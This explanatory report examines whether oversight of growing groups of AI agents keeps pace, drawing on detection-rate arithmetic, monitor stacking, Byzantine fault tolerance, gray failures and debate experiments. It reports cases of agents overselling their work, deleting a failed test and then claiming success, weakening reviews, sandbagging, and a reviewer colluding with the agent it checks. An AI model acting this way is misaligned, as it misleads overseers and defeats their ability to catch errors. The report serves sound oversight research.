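# Does oversight keep pace as groups of AI agents grow larger and more complex?

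## What overseeing many agents requires, and how the numbers grow

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes those steps as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts (for example, by running a program or editing a file), observes the outcome, and plans again. An agent collective is several agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone meant them to work together. Two agents form a collective if they exchange messages, or even if they only edit the same spreadsheet.

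The most familiar example is software development. A person asks for a new payment page in an online shop. The request goes to an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. It gives the page itself to one agent, the database to another and the tests to a third. Another agent then reviews the code and sends back whatever looks wrong before customers see it. Commercial coding tools already create worker agents in roughly this way. Outside software development, the practice was still rare in mid-2026. The organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted had many agents but seldom connected them on purpose, though the agents could still interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase.

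An overseer is any person, AI model or program that checks what agents do and can stop or correct them. A monitor is an automated overseer that reads agents' actions, messages or written reasoning and raises alarms. Developers typically use one advanced agent as a monitor to review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Such monitors are now the main form of oversight inside AI companies, which often build them from their own models, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026). People still handle the serious cases, but mostly those that a monitor has escalated.

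The behaviour a monitor looks for can be fairly mundane. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used an AI judge to score 8,600 real coding sessions for overselling (presenting work as more complete or better tested than it is) and monitor evasion (weakening the review process without the user's permission). In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, mentioned the deletion in its reasoning text, and then reported that the whole batch had succeeded. In sessions from a public dataset, 1.8% showed severe overselling and 1.9% showed severe monitor evasion. The rates were 0.1% and 0.0% in internal sessions at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, so the rate varies by setting and 2% is only a working figure.

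### What counts as keeping pace

Oversight keeps pace with a growing group if its detection rate and detection delay hold steady while the computing, money and human time spent on monitoring stay roughly proportional to those spent on the work. The detection rate is the share of real errors or violations that the overseer catches. The detection delay is the time from the start of a failure until an overseer recognises it.

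Suppose a team of ten agents has a reviewer that catches nine in ten errors within an hour, using a tenth of the team's budget. If the team grows to a thousand agents, spending on review may grow a hundredfold, but oversight has kept pace if it still catches nine in ten errors within an hour for a tenth of the budget. All three conditions must hold together, because an overseer can easily meet one by sacrificing another. It can stay within budget by reading only a sample of the transcripts (the recorded sequences of what each agent reasoned, did and received back), but it will then catch a smaller share of the errors. Reading everything twice can maintain the detection rate, but takes more time and money.

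Groups of agents can grow in several ways. The simplest is to add agents that work on separate tasks. This produces more transcripts, which more reviewers can in principle read at the same cost per transcript. Oversight is harder to scale when agents interact more, because reviewers can then see some of what matters only by reading transcripts together. More capable agents pose a different problem, because an overseer may read every line and still not see what is wrong.

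Recent evidence on capability is not encouraging. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an agent across UK AISI's tests of unreleased models. They found many of these properties weakening, some faster than they had expected. Giving the monitor more computing time is a partial remedy. In experiments in *Monitoring Monitorability*, it helped a weak monitor catch more of a strong agent's misbehaviour, and it helped more when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. But the extra time adds to the computing that monitoring requires, which also has to stay in proportion.

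### How errors escape as the group grows

The effect of numbers alone is a matter of arithmetic. Let each of n agents make an error with probability p, and let the overseer catch a share d of the errors. The chance that a given agent errs and gets past the overseer is p(1 − d). The chance that this does not happen is 1 − p(1 − d), and the chance that it happens to none of the n agents is that number multiplied by itself n times. So the chance that at least one error escapes is

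1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

Take p = 2% and d = 90%. Each agent then has a 0.2% chance of letting an error through, which sounds small.

| Agents | Expected errors | Expected escapes | Chance that at least one escapes | Detection rate needed to hold that chance at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2% | 90% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 18% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 86% | 99.9% |

As long as the probabilities are small, the risk depends almost entirely on the expected number of escapes, n × p × (1 − d). If n grows tenfold, the share of errors that the overseer misses has to shrink tenfold to compensate. Using better agents to cut p from 2% to 0.2% would reduce the risk as much as raising d from 90% to 99%.

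The overseer in the table keeps pace in detection, catching nine in ten errors at every size. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm one escaped error can do. If each is a minor bug that takes an hour to fix, a thousand agents produce a hundred times as many bugs as ten agents but also do a hundred times as much work, so the harm per unit of work stays the same. If a single escaped error can leak a customer database, the steady 90% is little reassurance, and the last column of the table matters more.

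Measured detection rates are well short of 99.9%. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a review panel that saw only the finished submissions cleared 33 of 505 runs in which an AI research agent had cheated, a miss rate of 6.5% (95% confidence interval 4.7% to 9.0%). In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had AI models audit transcripts that human reviewers had already labelled. With the auditors set to flag 5% of harmless transcripts, the strongest caught nearly all reward hacking (gaming a task's score) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding an ability). Consistent with the table, Hall and Thompson judge the auditors extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case.

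### Pairs, chains and shared files

Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten agents make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and a thousand make 499,500. If an overseer had to examine every pair, the checking would grow roughly with the square of n, while the agents' work would grow only with n. The overseer would have to check 4.5 pairs per agent in a team of ten and nearly 500 per agent in a team of a thousand.

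The number of possible pairs is an upper limit, though, and real traffic can fall far below it. If a thousand-agent group consists of one orchestrator and 999 workers that report only to it, there are 999 links to watch. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) simulated an auction with 100 AI bidders, a minority of which formed a secret cartel. The monitor inspected every scheduled handoff of information between agents, a total of 10 or 20 depending on the size of the cartel. That is about 0.1% or 0.2% of the 9,900 possible pairs, counting each direction separately as the experiment did. The total was low partly because the experimenters fixed the schedule of handoffs in advance. Agents that choose whom to contact might generate many more.

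Counting pairs also misses interaction depth, the number of times agents build on one another's output between the start of a task and its result. If ten agents work in a chain, each adds an error 2% of the time, and nobody corrects anything, the final result is faulty about 18% of the time. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

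Agents can also interact without sending messages. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list at o3's request and created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching, while people repeatedly told them there was no list. A monitor that read only the messages between agents would have missed the file that kept them believing the list existed.

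### Alarms, and the people who read them

A monitor's performance depends on how often it raises false alarms as well as how many real errors it catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, and even a low rate can produce many alarms. If a thousand agents take 500 actions each, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 500 false alarms. The overseer in the table would also catch 18 real errors, so a person reviewing every alarm would find a real error about once in every 29.

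At ten minutes per alarm, the alarms take about 86 hours to clear. If that many arrive every day, keeping up takes eleven people. With five people, the backlog grows by more than 270 alarms a day, and detection delays grow with it. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation, one way that oversight can fall behind even when the monitor is as accurate as before.

Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the number of false alarms but risk missing real problems. Hall and Thompson found that the harder an auditor tries to catch every real problem, the more false alarms someone has to review. The number of false alarms also depends on whether the monitor judges whole transcripts or single actions. Their 5% false-alarm rate applied to whole transcripts, so a thousand agents with one transcript each would produce about 50 false alarms. The same rate applied to each of 500,000 actions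 would produce 25,000. Judging whole transcripts takes far less human attention, but it means waiting until the agent has finished, and by then the harm may be done.

AI companies deal with this by stacking monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers in order: activation probes (detectors that read a model's internal signals using little compute), a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation, and a human response. If only flagged cases move up, the layers that need more compute or human time handle a small fraction of the traffic. But misses accumulate, because later layers never receive the cases an earlier one missed. Two layers that each catch 95% of what reaches them catch about 90% between them.

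Such filtering can greatly reduce the number of alarms. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and that about 1,000 had triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests. That is at most one alert in 10,000 runs, few enough for a human team to review. But the alert count is little help in estimating what share of errors the monitor caught. OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice, so this comparison leaves out the most worrying errors, which both they and the monitor missed.

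Reviewing agents' transcripts is expensive even when AI does the reading. According to Hall and Thompson, the evaluation organisation METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI usage to analyse about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked another AI company. That is about $300 per transcript. This was a one-off investigation and a poor guide to routine costs, but it helps explain why developers look for ways to read less. Instead of checking every step of a multi-agent system, *AgentSoV* (2026) selects a limited set of stages whose measurements best distinguish the possible sources of trouble. It is an open question whether a fixed number of checks can still cover a group as it grows, and no standard benchmark measures this yet.

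### Where the simple model can fail

The formula for escaped errors assumes that agents err independently, that the overseer has one fixed detection rate, and that any escaped error matters. Each of these assumptions may not hold in real systems.

Agents that run on copies of the same model may make the same mistake on the same case, and a monitor built from that model may miss it too. Engineers found correlated errors like these long ago in redundant programs and computer networks. When errors are correlated, failures occur less often than the formula predicts, but many happen at once.

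An overseer's detection rate also depends on the tasks it monitors. One detector in *HACKTRACE* (2026), built to spot shortcuts in AI-written code, caught 92% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. On the subset of tasks where the agent could edit the tests, it caught 71%. With a hundred agents and p = 2%, the formula gives a 15% chance of at least one escape at the first rate and 44% at the second. An overseer tested on the easier mix of tasks and deployed on the harder one would perform much worse than its operators expected.

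The last assumption can be too pessimistic. An error that the reviewing agent misses may do no more than waste work when an external checker tests the finished product by fixed rules, as a proof checker did for the AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The formula also treats every error as the act of a particular agent, so no choice of p and d can capture emergent failures, in which a group fails even though each agent's behaviour looks acceptable when judged separately. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures into three broad types according to what the agents want and what their operators want from them.

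- **Miscoordination** is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. One coding agent stores prices in cents, another reads them as dollars, and both pieces of code pass their own tests.
- **Conflict** is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Two companies' purchasing agents might each serve their owner faithfully and still drive each other into a ruinous bidding war. Making each agent loyal to its owner does not prevent this if the owners' interests diverge.
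- **Collusion** is cooperation where nobody wanted it, as when pricing agents that should compete keep prices high together.

A reviewer that reads one transcript at a time can't easily detect any of these. Collusion is the most troublesome for oversight because it can also undermine safety schemes that use one AI system to check another, a danger Hammond and colleagues list. The coding agent and its reviewer are such a pair. If the reviewer becomes more lenient with the coding agent, the detection rate falls without triggering an alert.

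## Redundant programs and large computer networks

A lenient reviewer does less damage if other reviewers check the same work. Engineers have long relied on this kind of redundancy in aircraft controls, railway signals and, later, data centres with thousands of servers, and they have decades of measurements of how often it fails.

### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all N versions at once and uses the output that most of them give. The method depends on the versions failing independently. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

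Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and every version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests and compared each version's 241 outputs per test with those of a heavily tested reference program.

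Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 tests with two or more failures.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. That mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 coincided with failures of the first. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and about half of all the faults appeared in two or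 more programs.

Knight and Leveson offer several possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also catch individual slips but miss common misconceptions. If so, the errors that reach a final reviewer are the ones the reviewer is most likely to share.

Calculations from the published counts show that voting still helped a good deal. A single version failed on about 702 tests per million on average, while at least two of three randomly chosen versions failed together on about 37 per million, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about 1.

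For a long time, the main objection to the method was that N versions cost about N times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. But versions from a single model may be less independent than the students' were, because copies of one model often make the same choices.

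### How many independent votes a group is worth

A standard formula shows how quickly correlation uses up the benefit of extra reviewers. Suppose n reviewers each give the same piece of work a score. Every score has variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average score is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent scores would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the group is worth:

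m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r between reviewers' mistakes is 0.3, ten reviewers count as about 2.7 independent ones, a hundred as 3.26 and a thousand as 3.33. The total never exceeds 1/r, however many reviewers are added. With a correlation of 0.1, ten reviewers are worth 5.3 independent ones, more than the thousand above, so a team would usually do better to spend its money on reviewers who make different mistakes than on more reviewers.

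The formula gives the variance of an average, and a majority vote can behave quite differently. If a thousand reviewers each misjudge 10% of cases, with r = 0.3, their errors could be distributed in at least two ways. In one, all the errors fall on a hard 27% of cases, where each reviewer independently errs 37% of the time. The majority is then almost always right, because 37% is less than half. In the other, every reviewer misjudges the same 3% of cases, none misjudges another 27%, and each independently errs 10% of the time on the remaining 70%. The majority is then wrong on 3% of cases, and adding reviewers makes no difference.

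A small correlation can also be more harmful than it looks. When one of Knight and Leveson's versions failed, another version picked at random failed on the same test about 1.8% of the time. If r is 0.018, three versions count as 2.9 votes under the formula, but trios failed about 34 times as often as they would have if failures were independent. For rare and serious errors, measuring joint failures directly seems safer than relying on an average correlation.

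### Agreement when some members may lie

Voting also requires every computer to receive the same values, but a broken or hijacked computer might send different values to different neighbours. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem for an army. A commander sends several lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. Engineers now call a fault Byzantine if it can make a component do anything at all, including send conflicting information to different parts of the system.

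With three members and one traitor, the problem has no solution. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant claims to have heard "retreat". Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which because the messages are the same in both cases. The first lieutenant has to obey "attack" in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, the other lieutenant obeys "retreat" for the same reason, so one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

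A fourth member breaks the tie. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what it heard, and each then takes the majority of its three reports.

- **One lieutenant is the traitor.** The commander says "attack" to everyone, and the traitor tells the others "retreat". Each loyal lieutenant holds two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", and attacks.
- **The commander is the traitor.** Two lieutenants hear "attack" and one hears "retreat". All three pass on what they heard, so all three hold the same set of reports and reach the same decision.

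In general, a group needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine faults. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains why. In a group of n members, f may never answer, so the group must be able to decide after hearing from n − f. But the silent members may only be slow, and then as many as f of those that answered could be faulty. The remaining n − 2f honest answers must still outnumber the f faulty ones, so n must be greater than 3f. A group of 1,000 can therefore tolerate at most 333 faulty members.

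The original method needs many messages because lieutenants also have to check what others say they heard, and then what others say about that. Four members with one traitor exchange 9 messages, while ten members with three traitors exchange 3,609. Lamport and colleagues found that unforgeable signatures remove the 3f + 1 requirement, since a traitor can no longer misreport what the commander wrote. Their result assumes that members can tell when a message has failed to arrive. On the internet, a message may just be late, so practical systems still need 3f + 1 members even though they use signatures.

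Castro and Liskov's system, PBFT, was the first practical design for such networks. A leader numbers each request and sends it to every other member. Each of those members then reports what it received to all the rest. Once any member, including the leader, has enough matching reports, it confirms this to all the rest. A network of n members therefore sends 2n(n − 1) messages per decision.

*HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) replaced the all-to-all rounds with votes sent only to the leader. The leader combines the votes into one compact signature that any member can check, then sends it to the group. Three rounds of voting, plus one set of messages before and one after, take about 8(n − 1) messages in a group of n members.

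| Members | Faulty members tolerated | Messages per decision, PBFT | Messages per decision, HotStuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 100 | 33 | 19,800 | 792 |
| 1,000 | 333 | 1,998,000 | 7,992 |

At 1,000 members, PBFT needs about 2,000 messages per member and HotStuff about 8. The gap widens when a leader fails, because the communication needed to replace it in PBFT grows with the cube of the number of members, but in HotStuff grows only in proportion to that number. Yin and colleagues ran HotStuff on more than 100 machines.

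HotStuff has the same hub-and-spoke shape as a group of AI workers reporting to one orchestrator. Its members can route everything through a leader they don't trust. The leader cannot forge their signatures, so a false vote count would not pass their checks. Readers have no such protection when an orchestrator summarises its workers' findings in prose, so someone has to go back to the workers' own reports to catch a bad summary.

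All these protocols ensure that members agree, but not that their result is correct. If every member has the same bug, they will all agree on a wrong result. Castro and Liskov assume that members fail independently. To make that realistic, they suggest giving each member different code, a different operating system and a different administrator. They also mention N-version programming, which is subject to the shared faults that Knight and Leveson measured.

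### Watching thousands of servers

In most large networks, far more effort goes into detecting ordinary breakdowns than into guarding against malicious servers. The obvious way to detect a failed server is to have every server regularly send every other server a short "I'm alive" message, called a heartbeat. With 1,000 servers, that takes 999,000 messages per round.

SWIM, a protocol that Das, Gupta and Motivala published in 2002, detects failed servers with a few thousand messages. In each round, every server contacts one other server at random and waits for a reply. If none comes, it asks a few others to try, in case the problem is its own connection. If they get no reply either, it marks the unresponsive server as suspect, and later as dead unless that server reports in time that it is still running. Servers spread this news by adding it to their routine messages.

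The average load on each server stays the same as the group grows, and the time until a server first notices a failure barely changes. The chance that no server contacts a given dead server in a round is about 35% with ten servers and about 37% with a thousand, because the number of servers that might make contact grows along with the number of servers to choose from. The average wait is about 1.6 rounds in any large group. Telling every server about the failure takes longer in a bigger group, but only by a few rounds for each tenfold increase in size.

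Judged by detection rate, delay and overhead together, this oversight keeps pace. But it does so by checking only whether a server answers promptly, which is very easy to check, so a server that promptly returns wrong results passes every time.

Finding out what servers are actually doing takes more data. One web search can touch thousands of machines, and any of them may slow the answer. Google's Dapper, which Sigelman and colleagues described in 2010, attaches an identifier to a request when it enters the system. Each server passes the identifier on and records when its part of the work began and ended. Engineers can then assemble the records into a tree that shows which step called which and how long each step took.

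Recording every request would have slowed some services noticeably, so the first production version of Dapper recorded one in 1,024. It kept the whole tree for each sampled request and nothing for the others. This is enough to catch common problems. If a fault affects 1% of ten million requests, the sample will include about 98 of the affected requests. But if a fault happens only once, the chance that Dapper recorded it is about 0.1%. The same limit applies to a company that reads a random sample of its agents' transcripts.

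### Failures that health checks miss

A server can have serious problems while its heartbeats look normal. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) define a gray failure as a case where at least one user of a system observes that it is unhealthy while the system's own monitor observes that it is healthy. They drew on their experience with Microsoft's Azure cloud and concluded that such cases lay behind most cloud incidents.

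In one example, a faulty driver cut a customer's virtual machine off from the network. The monitor detected no fault because the machine's heartbeats still reached it through a local channel on the host computer. The problem went undetected until a user noticed it and complained, and only then did repair begin.

Redundancy can also make a network more vulnerable to gray failures. Suppose a data centre has 40 central switches, and answering one request means contacting 200 servers through switches picked at random. The request has a 99.4% chance of passing through any given switch. If a switch fails completely, traffic flows around it. If it silently drops some packets, traffic keeps flowing through it and nearly every request slows down. If each switch has a 1% chance of being in this state, the chance that at least one is rises from 4% with four switches to 33% with forty.

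Huang, Guo and colleagues suggest monitoring several measures of a system's health instead of one, and sending test traffic that resembles what users do. They also see an advantage in size, because larger systems provide more reports. Many of the gray failures they investigated could be detected only by combining reports from many machines, since each machine had a partial view. Groups of AI agents could offer the same benefit if somebody collects what the agents notice about one another.

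Agents do seem prone to this kind of failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers corrupted messages between agents across 29,000 runs. In 21% of the failures, nothing signalled a problem at the time. Groups whose agents could reach one another by several routes still completed 53% of their tasks under message faults. Chains and hierarchies completed about 3%, because the right information had no other path to travel.

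### Overloads that outlast their cause

In other outages the failure is obvious but hard to end. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave the name metastable failure to a breakdown that continues after its trigger has gone, because the system's own behaviour sustains it.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives an example of how a system becomes vulnerable. A database can handle 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers, that handles 90% of requests, so the service can now accept 3,000 a second. If a restart wipes the cache, all 3,000 requests hit the database, most of them time out, and the users' programs send them again. The cache is running again within seconds, but it can refill only from successful answers, and the repeated requests overload the database so that very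 few succeed. The overload can therefore last for hours after a momentary fault.

Before the trigger, monitoring would have shown only a fast, efficient service. The weakness lay in how the parts would react to one another under stress, so this is an emergent failure in the sense used for AI agents. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combine queueing theory with simulations to try to predict the conditions under which a service could fail in this way.

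Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures. They attribute at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to such failures. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the 21 failures, and in more than half, engineers had to shed load, for example by turning requests away. Amazon's outage of 7 December 2021 lasted 9.3 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, welcomed Bronson and colleagues' account but pointed out that specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

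An outage in Azure's storage service, which Huang, Guo and colleagues recount, shows how a hidden fault and a feedback loop can combine.

1. One data server ran badly short of capacity. A bug in how servers reported their resources hid this from the storage manager, the program that decides where new data goes.
2. The manager kept sending data to the server, which crashed and restarted.
3. The restart made the server look healthy but did nothing about the shortage. The manager sent more data, and the server crashed again.
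4. After several restarts, a failure detector concluded that the server was beyond repair and took it out of service.
5. The system now had less storage in total, so the remaining servers came under more pressure. More of them ran short and went through the same cycle, until the failures cascaded through the service.

Customers' virtual machines were recording storage errors before the storage service's own monitoring detected a problem. The overseers also did much of the damage. Restarting a crashed server and retiring one that keeps crashing are both sensible rules, but here each restart or retirement put more load on the other servers. An orchestrator that restarts a failing agent, then gives its work to the others, could set off the same cycle if the task itself were causing the failures. Similarly, in the AI Village, the empty contact file kept the agents searching despite people's corrections.

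### Where AI agents differ from servers

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) argues for borrowing from this tradition. Like servers, agents work from local information, coordinate by sending messages, work in parallel on shared data, and sometimes fail. The lessons that depend only on those features probably carry over: having every agent check every other takes a lot of computation and communication, random sampling misses rare events, and retries can make an overload worse.

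The methods for recognising a failure are harder to transfer. Classical fault models assume well-defined failures, whereas a language model's failures can lie in the meaning of what it writes and may occur on one run but not the next. PBFT requires every member to be deterministic, so two healthy members given the same request always produce the same result, and a mismatch proves that something is broken. Two healthy coding agents given the same request will usually write different programs, and both may be right. A judge then has to decide whether the differences matter, and that judge can miss real failures or raise false alarms.

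Agreement is also less stable among agents than among servers. Servers keep a decision once they have committed to it, but *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents often revise their answers after reading one another's reasoning, so three agents that agree in one round may disagree in the next. A protocol therefore has to distinguish lasting agreement from coincidence, and each extra round of waiting takes more computing time.

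Servers also fail mostly without intent, and a failing disk does not adapt to the test that would expose it. An agent working towards a score may learn to produce reports that its reviewer accepts, which almost guarantees that its failures will be gray, meaning that the reviewer misses them. The Byzantine model allows for deliberate deceivers, but only if they make up less than a third of the members. If the members are copies of one model, a single shared error can push the number of faulty members past that limit.

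AI agents have one advantage over Lamport's lieutenants, who can only compare reports of an order and cannot tell whether it is wise. An agent can read an answer and try to work out whether it is correct.

### Byzantine methods tried on language models

Agents often fail to agree even when none of them is trying to prevent it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of the starting numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had any reason to prefer a particular number. Groups of 4 succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of 16 succeeded 33.3% of the time. In most failures, the agents were still talking when the rounds ran out. With the larger of two models, telling the agents that there might be traitors cut the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none.

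A decades-old filter can fix much of this. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and a varying number of traitors, who tried to pull the others towards opposite ends of the range. With two traitors, the honest agents agreed in only one of ten trials, although under classical theory a group of 17 can tolerate five. When a simple program removed the two highest and two lowest proposals in each round before the agents saw them, the honest agents agreed in all ten trials. Even with no traitors, a filter that removed six proposals from each end raised agreement from 60% to 100%.

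These results come from small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and much stronger agents may fail at quite different rates. The filter was also tested against a traitor that was easy to screen out. As Anand and Pappas point out, a traitor that proposed numbers from the middle of the range could get past it. The filter works by discarding the highest and lowest numbers, and there is no obvious way to rank research plans so that the same method could be used on them.

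A group whose answers are in words needs another way to decide whom to believe. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a method in which each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. They report that a group of seven could reach the right answer with six faulty members, compared with the classical limit of two.

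That result is weaker than it sounds. Zheng and colleagues used ten questions per task, chosen because strong models got them right and weak models got them wrong. The faulty members were mostly just weaker models and their confidence was not faked, so comparing confidence was enough to pick out the one good answer. The classical limit applies to members that may do anything, including lie about their confidence.

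In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested groups of four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that gave poor answers and always claimed full confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, with every agent connected to every other, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% under the confidence method. Lee and colleagues' own method ignores the confidence that senders claim. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards some of the worst, and revises its own answer in light of the rest. With this method, average accuracy stayed at 69.5%.

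The confidence method failed even with stronger models. In a test on competition mathematics, each group had three adversaries and four agents running GPT-5.6-sol, which solved every problem when working alone. The four agents' accuracy fell to 10% after the group conferred using the confidence method, and to 93% with Lee and colleagues' method. A group that relies on its members' own reports of their reliability can apparently perform much worse than its best member, however good that member is.

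Independent scoring requires more model calls. Each agent makes one call to answer the question, then two more per round to score its neighbours and revise its answer, so seven agents conferring for six rounds make 91 calls instead of the 7 needed to answer alone. The number of calls per agent does not grow with the group, but the amount each agent has to read does. An agent needs at least F + 1 neighbours to withstand F bad ones, so if each agent had to withstand 100 bad neighbours, it would have to score at least 101 answers in every round. Lee and colleagues' largest experiment had nine agents, which answered single questions without tools.

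## Debate between AI agents: what more debaters and more rounds add

Researchers use the word "debate" for two different procedures. In a round-table debate, which is meant to reduce errors, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a vote usually decides the final answer. In a judged debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model. This procedure is meant to achieve scalable oversight, which means letting a weaker overseer reliably supervise a more capable system.

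In most experiments, extra debaters and rounds have added little to either procedure. These results fall well short of the theory of judged debate, in which the judge's work hardly grows as the arguments get longer.

### Talking compared with voting

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work. The researchers had three copies of the model behind ChatGPT solve a problem separately, then showed each copy the other two answers and asked it to update its own. On arithmetic, a single copy was right 67% of the time, a majority vote of three copies 69%, and a debate 82%. On school maths problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. Accuracy on arithmetic kept rising as the researchers added agents, and it rose with extra rounds up to about four. In some debates, the group found the right answer even though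 every agent started out wrong.

Du and colleagues also saw groups converge on wrong answers and then confidently affirm them. Their comparison gave debate an advantage, because the three debating agents answered twice each, producing six answers, while the vote counted only three.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) instead gave debate more computation than voting. Five copies of a small model answered each question, and the vote counted only those answers. The debates added two, three or five rounds in which every agent read all the others' answers and revised its own. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

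| | One agent | Vote of five | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 3 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |
| Answers generated | 1 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 30 |

Voting beat debate while using a third as many answers or fewer. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods scored within roughly 1.5 points of each other on four benchmarks.

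Some of debate's early success may have come from how answers were marked. Choi and colleagues told every agent to put its final answer in a fixed format so that a program could find it. On school maths problems, the vote scored 94% and the debate 89%. When they used an older rule for picking out answers, which marked many correct ones as wrong, the vote scored 67% and the debate 75%.

A stricter comparison gives debate and voting the same number of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open models this way, comparing a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine independent answers.

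| | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate and the vote both clearly beat a single agent, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) because each agent had to reread the others' answers. Across 80 teams that each mixed three different models, debate scored about one point lower than a vote among the same models. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), however, found that debate did slightly better than voting on average when both had the same computing limit.

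### Why talk alone may add nothing

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent keeps a tally of points for each possible answer, and the points set its chance of giving that answer. Suppose there are two options, and every agent starts with 3 points for the right one and 2 for the wrong one. Each agent then has a 60% chance of being right. A round of debate among five agents goes like this:

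1. Each agent picks an answer at random, with the chances its points give.
2. Every agent reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one point to an option for each agent that chose it.
3. Each agent answers again, using its new tally.
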